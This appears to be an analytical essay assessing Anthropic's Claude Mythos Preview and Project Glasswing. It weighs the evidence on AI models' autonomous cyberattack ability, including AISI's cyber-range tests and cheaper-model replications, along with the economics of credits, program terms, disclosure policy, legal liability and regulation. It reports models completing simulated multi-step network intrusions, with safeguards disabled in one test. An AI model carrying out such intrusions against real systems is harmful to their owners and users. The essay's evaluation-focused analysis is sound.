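The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models on tasks it designs itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports AISI's main result on Mythos, which came from two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level versions, which no model could complete before April 2025.

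The harder kind is a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to complete a long attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network, and the attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos could not complete the other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the result showed little about its skill with the industrial part.

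AISI then received a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

This explains some of the confusion over whether OpenAI had caught up. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* was right about the earlier version of Mythos, since both models averaged around 22 steps. The newer version did better, but over only ten attempts. If the newer Mythos and GPT-5.5 were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, Mythos would get at least six of the nine about 18% of the time by luck. The Cooling Tower result also suggests that the newer Mythos is better, because no other model had finished that range, but it rests on only three successes.

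AISI's shorter tasks could no longer distinguish between the best models. Mythos solved the six longest on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Models that differ greatly in ability can all get full marks on easy tasks, so a tie on these tasks is poor evidence that the models are equally capable.

These tests are strong evidence that the capability is real, because AISI wrote and ran the tasks itself and published the model's failures along with its successes. AISI also disclosed the tests' limits. The ranges had no active defenders and little of the protective software that companies use, and the model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

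But AISI tested how well the model attacks, not whether Glasswing protects anyone. The model would get the same scores even if the program protected no one. The results are much stronger evidence for Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos than for its claims about what the partners have achieved with it.

### Matching the finds with cheaper models

Within days of the launch, skeptics tried to show that finding the flaws Anthropic had showcased didn't require Mythos. Aisle's test became the most influential, and Schneier relied on it in April. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight smaller models the part of FreeBSD's code that contained Anthropic's best-known find, explained how the code was used, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens (the word fragments developers use as a unit for pricing).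 The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only one of the eight worked out the whole problem, and another classified the code as robust.

The main objection is that Fort had already done the hardest part. Anthropic's model searched a large body of code, while Aisle's models received the one function that contained the flaw, along with hints. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the skeptics' arguments, makes this case and notes that many well-known critics cited the test. Fort himself wrote that the test didn't show that small models could find the flaw unaided, but some people who cited the test left that out.

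A reader later gave one of the models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs but also flagged the repaired version in 12 of 18, so their warnings about the flawed version are weak evidence that they had found the flaw. Suppose ten of a program's 10,000 functions are flawed, and a model flags all ten along with two-thirds of the sound ones. Somebody would have to check 6,670 warnings to find the ten flaws. The real false-alarm rate would probably be lower, since most sound code looks less suspicious than a repaired flaw.

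Fort answered the objection with a better experiment, described in *System Over Model*. A simple scanner gives a cheap model one whole file at a time, prompts it to look for flaws, and then has it recheck its findings several times. Six models scanned the 1,653-line file with the FreeBSD flaw and found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. On the repaired file, they wrongly reported it in only one of 18 runs. One small model that had failed all three runs on the repaired function passed all three on the repaired file, and because the model was the same, the improvement came from the system around it.

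Fort then ran the scanner on the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. The scan took ten hours with one of OpenAI's cheapest models and produced hundreds of findings. Fort's team examined the top 30 to 40 using other AI tools and reported several to FreeBSD. A maintainer confirmed at least one as a real bug, and the security team began investigating another that had been in the code for about 26 years. Fort said that weekend's scans and tests cost under $100 in model fees, not counting the time people spent reviewing the results.

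This largely answers the objection that cheap models work only on code somebody has picked out for them. It doesn't show that they work as well as Mythos, because Fort reviewed only the highest-ranked findings and nobody ran Mythos on the same files with the same budget.

An outside rerun supports both halves of that judgment. In *System Over Model, Tested*, a researcher who goes by clearbluejar ran Aisle's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two free models that can run on a home computer. Both missed the known flaw on the first try. When clearbluejar repeated the relevant steps, one model found it in 17 of 17 runs, and the other kept it through triage in 11 of 14. A single run is therefore weak evidence, whether it succeeds or fails. False alarms were the more persistent problem. In one first run, the scanner rated 30 findings as valid, but only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the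 known flaw. An extra check for whether an attacker could reach the code cut the 30 to 5. That check also kept the known flaw when clearbluejar added it to the list.

Niels Provos, a security engineer, tried the OpenBSD flaw because he had added it to the code himself in 1998. According to APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), he found it again with publicly available Claude models and confirmed that it could crash the system, but he knew where it was and had to guide the model manually. He then improved his setup and found previously unknown flaws in four widely used projects. In one of them, a Chinese model that anyone can download found an 18-year-old flaw. Each search with the Claude models cost between $30 and $150. These finds are better evidence than the OpenBSD result because nobody had told the models where to look. However, Provos withheld the projects' names until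 the maintainers could respond, so readers can't yet check his claims, just as they can't check most of Anthropic's ledger.

Security consultant Davi Ottenheimer drew the broadest conclusion from this work, advising company boards in *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing* (2026) not to pay extra for Mythos until somebody had verified what it could do. The brief relies mostly on other people's tests, but it adds a two-minute, $0.75 run with two cheaper Claude models. They produced eight findings, two of which matched ones Anthropic had showcased. Like the other replications, this run came after Anthropic had announced what to look for.

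Ottenheimer argues that Mythos may have found the FreeBSD flaw by recalling its training data rather than by analyzing the code. FreeBSD had copied the code from elsewhere and never applied a 2007 fix. That fix was public, so it was probably in the model's training data. If Mythos did rely on it, the find is weaker evidence of the model's reasoning than Anthropic implied, though the repair helped FreeBSD's users just as much. But the cheap models were probably trained on the same fix. The argument therefore weakens Aisle's eight-out-of-eight result as much as Anthropic's claim, and makes this flaw a poor test for either side.

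Some of the brief's other evidence is weaker. Like VulnCheck, it counts unreported candidates as unpatched. It also reduces Mozilla's 271 Firefox flaws to "roughly three" based on the published advisories, although one advisory can cover many bugs. However, Ottenheimer said in advance that a list of verified CVEs with steps to reproduce them would be persuasive. Anthropic's ledger now includes such steps for findings whose disclosure period has ended, so outsiders can at least test those.

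### A contest with planted flaws

These disputes would be easier to settle if someone knew how many flaws there were to find. DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up such a test in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. Organizers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs, and teams entered AI systems that had to find and repair them without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe it as the largest competition so far for such systems.

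An earlier DARPA contest used simplified programs on an artificial type of computer, so its results were hard to apply to ordinary software. The later contest used projects that people depend on. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on one of the finalist systems, the finalists had three unscored practice rounds before one scored round, and the systems ran in an isolated environment to keep the competition fair.

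The organizers knew which flaws they had planted, so they could count the ones that every system missed. DARPA announced in August 2025 that the finalists had together found 54 planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Anthropic can't calculate what share of flaws Mythos finds, because nobody knows how many remain in the 1,000 or more projects it has scanned.

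The finalists also had to release their systems as open source, so a skeptic can rerun them or look for shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the code and the records of what each system did, and discussed them with the organizers and all the finalist teams. Outsiders have no comparable access to Glasswing's model, its instructions or its failed searches.

Planted flaws have their own weakness, because organizers may insert mistakes that are easier to spot than the ones that survive for decades, and a system can get good at finding the kind that organizers like to plant. The contest also ended before Mythos existed and compared whole systems, so its results don't show which model is best. Another contest could show this if organizers gave every entrant the same code and budget, ran each model both in its developer's own system and in a shared one, and deducted points for false alarms.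 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Aisle could all enter. A developer that believed in its model would have good reason to accept, so a refusal would be some evidence of doubt.

### Was Mythos better than other models?

The answer depends on whether the task is finding a flaw or turning it into an attack. Schneier made this distinction in April, and thought it gave defenders an advantage for now because they only need to find flaws. When he denied in June that Mythos was better than other models, he was referring only to finding flaws.

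The evidence shows that Mythos was ahead at turning flaws into attacks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure this skill, into a single score. The version of Mythos that Glasswing members received was about seven months ahead of the trend among leading models, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5. These estimates overlap, and some of the scores came from the developers' own tests, but results from AISI's cyber ranges also put Mythos ahead. Fort's small models were also weakest at this skill. They could discuss how an attack might work, but none came up with the method Mythos had used to get past the main obstacle.

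The evidence is much less clear for finding flaws. Epoch AI counted serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organizations and found that they exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. A large improvement in the model could explain this rise, but so could a large increase in spending, since Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The counts alone can't show how much the model's improvement contributed.

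Direct comparisons have had mixed results. Mozilla found far more flaws in Firefox with Mythos than with an older Claude model, but it may have searched harder with Mythos. According to Ottenheimer, Cisco ran six leading models over 1.8 billion lines of code and found that its results did not depend on Mythos. Cisco was a Glasswing launch partner, so it had little reason to play Mythos down, but we would need to know how many flaws each model found, and at what cost, to judge the result. Aisle reports that it found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning and fixing it. That shows Mythos missed some, and Aisle had the disadvantage of going second. But the comparison is between Aisle's whole system and Anthropic's, and nobody knows how many flaws Aisle missed.

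Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's advantage was probably more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws matter. The claim about false alarms is plausible, because a model that can build a working attack can use it to check its own findings. The claim about judgment is harder to accept fully, because maintainers often rated flaws lower than Claude did. Fewer false alarms would still be an advantage, since most of the human work is checking findings. Aisle's scanner found a real bug for very little money, but it also produced hundreds of findings that somebody had to sort.

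Schneier was therefore right that Anthropic hadn't shown Mythos to be better at finding flaws, but he went too far in saying that it wasn't. The cheap replications prove that the ability wasn't exclusive to Mythos, but Mythos could still be better at it, just as one of two people who solve the same puzzle may be ten times faster. A commenter on Schneier's blog made a similar point, that Schneier couldn't rule the claim out without the data he had just complained Anthropic wouldn't release.

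Later models have made it much harder to argue that Mythos is unique, even for attacks. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models solved the institute's hardest range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The range, Zero Energy, has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. However, no security team was watching the range, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had turned off the safeguards that restrict the public version.

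AISI did not include an Anthropic model in that test, so the test can't show which company is ahead. CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of complete attacks, allows a rough comparison. Epoch AI lists Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 29% and Mythos 5 at 37%, and says the benchmark's maker, the security company Irregular, confirmed that different developers' scores were comparable. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* later gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 27% and GPT-6 Astra 59%. If the test stayed the same, GPT-5.6 Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview, and GPT-6 Astra clearly passed Mythos 5.

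## Reading the terms, the money and the binding commitments

Price lists, program terms, policies and legal filings are better evidence than test results when judging how much Anthropic will spend on fixing the flaws Mythos finds and what it owes the people who fix them. Even a perfect test of the model couldn't show either, but readers can work out from these documents what a developer would lose by breaking its word.

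### What $100 million in credits buys

When it launched Glasswing, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations. After the free period, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens Mythos Preview read (input) and $125 for every million it wrote (output). At those prices, $100 million in credits buys at most 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. If the model reads ten tokens for each one it writes, the credits cover about 2.7 trillion input tokens and 270 billion output tokens.

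The FreeBSD kernel that Aisle scanned has about 7.5 million lines. At roughly ten tokens a line, reading it once with Mythos Preview would cost about $1,900. A careful scan involves rereading code many times and writing out long chains of reasoning. Even if that made it cost a hundred times as much, the credits would pay for more than 500 scans of that size, which is a substantial amount of work whatever Anthropic's reasons for offering the credits.

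Anthropic's promise of up to $100 million in credits could cost it much less than that. Suppose, with an invented figure, that running the model costs Anthropic a quarter of the list price. The credits would then cost it $25 million if participants used all of them, and $12.5 million if they used half. Anthropic would have kept its promise in both cases, because it promised "up to" $100 million. It also set the list price, and if it had set it twice as high, it could have announced $200 million for the same number of tokens.

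Credits can also bring in customers. Suppose 100 organizations each use $100,000 in credits, which costs the developer $2.5 million in total. If 20 of them then become customers who each spend $200,000 a year, the developer earns $4 million in the first year and keeps $3 million after paying for the computing, which is more than the credits cost. A cash grant to a maintainer has no comparable return.

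The credits may have cost Anthropic more than this, because a developer that is short of computing power has to turn away paying customers or rent extra capacity to serve the free ones. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that spending on short-term computing pushed Anthropic from a profit in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss in the third. If capacity was that tight while participants were using their credits, the true cost may have been close to the list price. But Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, so even the full $100 million equals about 13 hours of sales at that rate, which is too small an expense to be much evidence of sincerity.

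### The $4 million in cash

The donations are easier to value, though part of the money may not have been new. Anthropic gave $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation and $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two security initiatives at the Linux Foundation. Three weeks earlier, the Linux Foundation (2026) had announced $12.5 million for the same two initiatives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and two of their subsidiaries. AWS put its share at $2.5 million. If all five corporate groups gave the same amount, Anthropic's share was also $2.5 million, the same sum it listed in April.

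Anthropic wrote in April that it had "donated" this money, so it may have counted its March gift as part of Glasswing. It may instead have given the same sum twice. Anthropic or the Linux Foundation could easily confirm which happened.

Cash is more useful than its share of the total suggests, because it can pay people. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, $4 million would pay for 40,000 hours of work, or almost eight hours for each of the 5,087 reports that maintainers had received by November. That would be enough time to assess every report and fix many of the problems. But Anthropic gave the money to foundations, so volunteers who work on its reports may never receive any of it.

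### Larger pledges, few spending figures

Most of the later pledges were also in credits. In June Anthropic offered up to $15 million in credits to state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with awards of up to $100,000 for smaller governments, according to Hoodline's *Claude Cash Blitz* (2026). In August Anthropic announced the Defender Advantage Fund, which offers $35 million in credits to organizations that help open-source maintainers. The grants are for patching flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and patches in ways other projects can copy, and redesigning software to rule out whole classes of attack.

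These are better aims than finding more flaws, given how many reports are waiting for a patch, but the money comes as credits, which suit them less well. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) objects that "credits are not maintainers", and that they help only projects that already have people to run the model. The objection is strongest for projects run by a single overworked volunteer. An organization with its own engineers could use the credits to write and test patches for many such projects, and Anthropic is starting with a few large grants to organizations of that kind. If those engineers then struggle to get maintainers to review the patches, the delay will have shifted from writing patches to reviewing them.

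OpenAI's pledges have grown much faster. An early OpenAI grant program gave out a $1 million fund in increments of $10,000, as a mix of credits and direct funding. Developments Today's *A cyber defense program built around controlled access* reports that the company was offering $10 million in credits by April 2026. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to Daybreak for defenders with small budgets.

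OpenAI's $1 billion figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI says in one place that it covers access, training, technical support and partnerships, and in another that it is $1 billion in subsidized access alone. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* calls it credit against OpenAI's own products, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* also notes that it isn't cash. "Subsidized" may also mean discounted instead of free. If a utility gets half off a $100,000 bill, OpenAI might count either $50,000 or $100,000 toward its total.

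OpenAI wants defenders to use the whole $1 billion within six months, which would be very fast. If each recipient used $100,000, the most that Anthropic offers a small local government, OpenAI would need 10,000 recipients. That is five times the number of organizations and workspaces it had approved for Daybreak by September. Larger utilities could use more, and training and support may account for some of the money. Still, small organizations may struggle to use $100,000, because someone has to set up the scans and deal with the results. OpenAI warns on its application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, that expressing interest doesn't guarantee eligibility, funding, access to a model or a particular timeline.

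The announcements contain little about what recipients have spent. The only sum they include that a developer reports having paid out is $4 million in donations, from Anthropic's August summary of Glasswing. Anthropic gave no figure for the credits that open-source foundations had received. It promised to name the first recipients of its new fund within weeks. OpenAI described how water utilities under attack had used an earlier offer of up to $1 million in credits to review code and test fixes, but did not say how much of the offer they used.

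Spending figures would let outsiders calculate what the programs achieve for the money. If Glasswing's partners had used the entire $100 million to find the 129,000 verified vulnerabilities that Anthropic reports, the model would have cost about $775 per vulnerability. That might be cheap compared with human testers, or poor value if most of the flaws were trivial. OpenAI's six months end in early March 2027, so outsiders know when to ask it for the amounts that defenders received, used and left to expire, with separate totals for utilities, governments and open-source projects.

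### The terms of membership

A program's terms determine who can take part and what participants can tell the public. Anthropic publishes some of its terms, and outsiders have to infer the rest from what members do.

| Term | What is public | What would tell outsiders more |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing members | Invitation at first; since October, published requirements for each tier | Numbers of applications, refusals and reasons |
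| Publishing unfavorable results | Members may share findings and best practices | The exact wording on results about the model itself |
| Reporting outcomes | Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days | Whether members must report what they fix |
| Disclosure deadlines | 90 days until the end of 2026, then 30 or 45 | How often Anthropic grants an extension or makes an exception |
| End date | Credits last for the "research preview" | A calendar date, and what happens to unused credits |
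| Changing the terms | Anthropic can withdraw access if it sees a violation | Any right to notice or appeal |

The rules on choosing members have improved the most. At first Anthropic picked them itself, and a rejected company had no published standard to appeal to. Under the current rules, which Anthropic updated on October 6, a security-testing firm can qualify for consideration at the middle tier, Red Team Access, with a recent CVE credit in its own name or any of several memberships and accreditations. Smaller firms can instead show a year-old business registration, public information about their services, two certified testers and recent client work. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval, but a firm that meets them and is turned down can now cite them in a complaint. The top tier is more opaque, since Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government and sets no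 target date for a decision.

It is less clear what members can publish. Glasswing began with confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic loosened in the spring so that members could share findings with other companies' security teams, regulators and the public. Anthropic says partners had asked for the agreements, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. This is believable, because a bank would not want its supplier describing the security weaknesses in its network. But Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, objected that no contract should keep a company from warning others about urgent risks.

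Permission to share findings doesn't necessarily include permission to criticize the model. Suppose a member tests Mythos on the picture library and finds that nine of its ten warnings are false. The member could tell the library's maintainer about the one real flaw and still be unsure whether it could publish the error rate. Stenberg signed a contract for access, though he never used the model directly, and Cisco was a launch partner, yet both made unflattering results public. But we wouldn't know about any companies that stayed silent out of caution. A journalist could start by reading the current terms, because applicants have to accept them before applying and approved members can download a copy.

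Anthropic kept its promise to report within 90 days, as the dashboard appeared after 45. But it promised only that partners would share information with one another "to the extent they're able". Only some partners answered the later survey, which suggests that reporting outcomes was voluntary. If so, Anthropic missed an easy opportunity at the start. Companies were eager to join, and it could have required each member to report every quarter how many flaws it had found, fixed and dismissed in exchange for credits.

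Access can also end suddenly. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it at its "sole discretion" when it sees activity that violates its policies. Quoting only "sole discretion" makes the clause sound worse than it is, though Anthropic does decide what counts as a violation. The more serious interruption so far was the pause that followed the White House's order in June, and it was unrelated to any member's conduct. A defender who depends on one restricted model therefore needs a backup, even if the developer fully intends to keep its promises.

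Members generally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, although some organizations are exempt. This condition may be better evidence of sincerity than the credits, because it drives customers away. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing for its stock market listing, Mowshowitz (2026) lists data-retention problems with the related Fable model among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, and notes that the filing discusses them. A company interested only in sales would have had reason to drop the requirement. Retained data may have commercial value too, but the lost business makes the requirement harder to dismiss as publicity.

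### Shorter disclosure deadlines

Anthropic plans to shorten its 90-day disclosure period for vulnerabilities it reports from January 1, 2027. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it will aim to share details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and of others after 45, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. It will usually withhold the full technical details for 30 days after a patch so that users have time to install it.

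Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity flaw in the picture library on January 4. If the maintainer releases a patch on January 14, Anthropic can tell defenders about the flaw then and publish the full details around February 13. If there is no patch, the flaw becomes public on February 3, or on February 17 if the maintainer is making progress and asks for the 14-day extension. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the target is seven days, with a possible seven more.

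The change should make the program easier to judge, because outsiders can examine serious findings months earlier. It may also protect users from attackers who find the same flaw independently. But many maintainers already seem to miss the 90-day deadline. If Anthropic holds overstretched projects to 30 days, it will publish serious flaws before users can fix them. If it exempts most of those projects, the new deadline will have much less effect than it appears to. Outsiders will be able to tell which happened from the share of flaws that Anthropic publishes without a patch and the share for which it extends the deadline.

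The policy leaves room for exceptions. Most of its commitments begin with words like "aim" and "generally", and Anthropic reserves the right to adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances. Some flexibility is sensible, since a flaw in a power plant's controls may take longer to fix than one in a photo app, but the qualifications also make the policy difficult to violate. Anthropic writes that a human security researcher has "generally" reviewed and confirmed the finding in every report it sends. Yet outside firms had reviewed just over a third of the reports on its November dashboard. Perhaps Anthropic doesn't mean the sentence to cover projects that ask for unchecked findings, or its own staff reviewed some of the other reports. Even so, a maintainer who read only the policy would expect far more checking than many of the reports have had.

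### From free access to paid products

Anthropic opened its code-scanning product, Claude Security, to all Enterprise customers three weeks after the Glasswing launch. *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) mentions Mythos Preview and Glasswing before presenting Claude Security as a way for many more organizations to protect their code. The product then ran on a weaker model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 scans in August, and customers pay ordinary token rates for them. Anthropic's sales page, *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, cites Mozilla's Firefox fixes and describes Glasswing.

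Glasswing therefore helps to sell Claude Security, but this does not show that Anthropic created the program for that purpose. An earlier version of the product, Claude Code Security, existed before Glasswing, and hundreds of organizations had tested it. Investors had also noticed the technology's commercial potential. Fortune (2026) reported that shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and several other security companies fell by 5% to 11% when news of Mythos leaked in March. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks then joined Glasswing as launch partners, and by the end of April both were building Claude into their own products. They may have judged it the best tool for their customers, and they may also have preferred to resell a competitor's technology rather than compete with it.

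OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Daybreak works through Codex Security, the company's product for finding and fixing flaws in code, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Daybreak Aims to Find, Fix, and Verify Software Vulnerabilities Faster*. The September announcement that promised $1 billion for poorer defenders also introduced more than 35 products and services from partners that use OpenAI's models. On its page for prospective partners, OpenAI uses the language of a sales channel, inviting them to combine its models with their own "customer relationships".

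The case for these products is that most people will never use a restricted model directly. A hospital with two IT workers can't run its own vulnerability research, but it may already pay a security company to watch its network. If that company adds Mythos to its service, the hospital benefits without learning how to use it. Selling the service may also work better than giving it away, because a customer that pays for scans has a reason to fix the flaws they find. Anthropic reports that Claude Security customers patch quickly, which fits this view, but this is the company's account of its own product and should be checked like its other numbers.

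Both readings can be true, and sales figures can't distinguish between them because sales would grow under either. Anthropic and OpenAI could provide better evidence by reporting how many organizations kept scanning after their credits ran out, what they paid, and how many serious flaws they fixed before and after. If the poorest recipients stop scanning and large companies continue, the credits worked mainly as a free trial. AI developers could also guarantee that any flaw a paid scan finds in shared open-source code is promptly reported to the project's maintainer, so that people who aren't customers also benefit.

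Admission to these programs has become a selling point. Elisity, whose software divides networks into small zones to contain intruders, advertises that it is a verified participant in Anthropic's program and the first company of its type to announce this. Verification means Anthropic approved the company's intended use of Claude, but customers could easily mistake it for a judgment on the quality of Elisity's product.

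### When a false statement has consequences

A developer has more reason to be careful with some statements than with others. The table lists these statements roughly from the weakest legal consequences to the strongest under US law.

| Where the statement appears | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| Blog post | Criticism; action by consumer-protection agencies if it misleads people about a product |
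| Published policy | Usually the developer can rewrite it, but misleading customers who rely on it can also be unlawful |
| Contract | The other party can sue, but outsiders usually can't |
| Securities filing | Investors can sue, and regulators can seek penalties |
| Statement covered by California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |

This is only a rough order, because the wording of a claim matters as much as the document it appears in. Anthropic said in April that Mythos might "reshape cybersecurity", and nobody could prove that false, wherever the company printed it. But if a blog post claimed that maintainers had patched 629 flaws when they had patched 62, that would be a specific falsehood that could mislead customers.

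US agencies have already acted against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) obtained $400,000 in penalties from two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, for claiming to use AI in ways they did not. The same year, DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that it had never tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. A company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim about its product before making it, so the FTC didn't have to show that the service was worse than a lawyer. Anthropic estimated that its partners' true impact was at least five times the survey total. Under this standard, that estimate would be riskier in an advertisement for Claude Security than in a general account of Glasswing, unless the company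 had good evidence about the partners who didn't answer.

A 2025 FTC case is even more relevant to the arguments about vulnerability counts. Workado advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the company had built the tool for academic writing and that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text. Anthropic would run a similar risk if it told customers that 94% of all Claude's security findings were real. Its dashboard correctly limits that figure to reviewed findings, but a salesperson or partner might leave out that limit.

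These companies all settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The cases also concerned products and services that people paid for. A maintainer who loses time to a useless free report probably has no legal claim against the sender.

Claims to investors carry more risk. Once a company's registration statement takes effect, people who buy the shares can sue over a materially false statement in it, or an important omission that makes the rest misleading, generally without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Anthropic submitted *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, before selling shares to the public. Readers' protection comes from the threat of a lawsuit rather than from the SEC, which may not have checked the document. The cover carries the standard warning that the agency has not judged its accuracy.

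A filing is most useful when read next to the company's publicity. A reader can check whether Anthropic repeats each prominent claim about Glasswing to investors, weakens it or leaves it out. A weakened claim is the most informative, because it suggests that the company's lawyers were less sure of it than its publicists. An omission means less, since a filing needs to cover only what matters to investors, and $100 million in credits is small beside Anthropic's revenue. The company's tone does seem to change with the audience. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic wanted to show investors a grand mission but also to "sound as much as possible like a normal company", and thought it was playing down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety.

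SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is aimed more directly at AI developers. It forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their most advanced models or about how they manage those risks. It also forbids large developers from misstating how well they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident qualify, including a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

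Most of the disputed claims about defender-first programs fall outside that definition. Anthropic would probably not violate SB 53 by inflating its count of patched image libraries, but it might by falsely claiming that its safeguards would stop Mythos from attacking a power grid on its own. The maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. Anthropic took in that much every eight minutes in the third quarter, so the prospect of a public lawsuit by the attorney general is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

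## Testing whether a program influences regulation

SB 53 doesn't cover most of what developers say about their cyber programs, and critics worry that the programs will shape later laws. They make three claims, often without distinguishing them. The first is deflection, in which a program persuades officials that the industry is handling the problem, so they drop or weaken a rule. The second is capture, in which a program steers officials toward rules that large developers can easily meet and small ones can't. The third is alarm, in which publicity about a dangerous model makes governments want rules they would otherwise have ignored.

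| Claim | What the developer asks for | What governments do | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflection | Voluntary commitments in place of a law | Cite the program when they drop or weaken a rule | Every developer the rule would have covered |
| Capture | Rules close to its own practice, with high fixed costs or favors for program members | Adopt the developer's wording, or tie exemptions to membership | Large developers, at the expense of small ones |
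| Alarm | Nothing, or less than it gets | Impose measures the developer didn't want, and cite the model | The public, if the danger is real; possibly nobody, if it isn't |

Deflection makes officials less likely to regulate and alarm makes them more likely to, so a critic who accuses Glasswing of both has to explain which officials were reassured and which were alarmed. Capture and alarm can more easily occur together, because frightened officials who don't understand the technology may ask the company that frightened them to draft the rules.

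### How officials reacted to Mythos

Anthropic brought Mythos to the Trump administration's attention on April 7, the day it announced Glasswing, as Steidler recounts in *The Obernolte-Trahan AI Proposal* (2026). Officials in several countries then met with banks to assess the risks, and by early May the White House was considering rules for releasing new models.

In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI writes that the administration had spent months dismissing national security worries about AI and had mostly tried to override state safety laws. After the Mythos announcement, the administration reversed its position, and senior officials even considered requiring companies to get approval before releasing a model, as drug makers must.

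In Congress, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, agreed to sponsor a bill with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had sought a Democratic partner for months. Trahan wrote that the Mythos announcement had motivated her. The bill, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, would make large developers publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026).

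The bill may have gained a sponsor because of Mythos, but little of its content came from Mythos. Bullock notes that some of the transparency provisions come almost word for word from California's SB 53, which became law in 2025. As part of the compromise, the draft would also have blocked states for three years from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed but opposed passing it as written, mainly because of this restriction. Alarm in Washington could therefore have weakened California's powers without any developer asking for it.

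Many security professionals were calmer than the officials. Six weeks after the launch, Reuters' *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) concluded that early fears of a dramatic rise in hacking looked exaggerated. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, called Mythos a real technical advance but saw "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers", according to Insurance Journal's reprint of the analysis, *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026).

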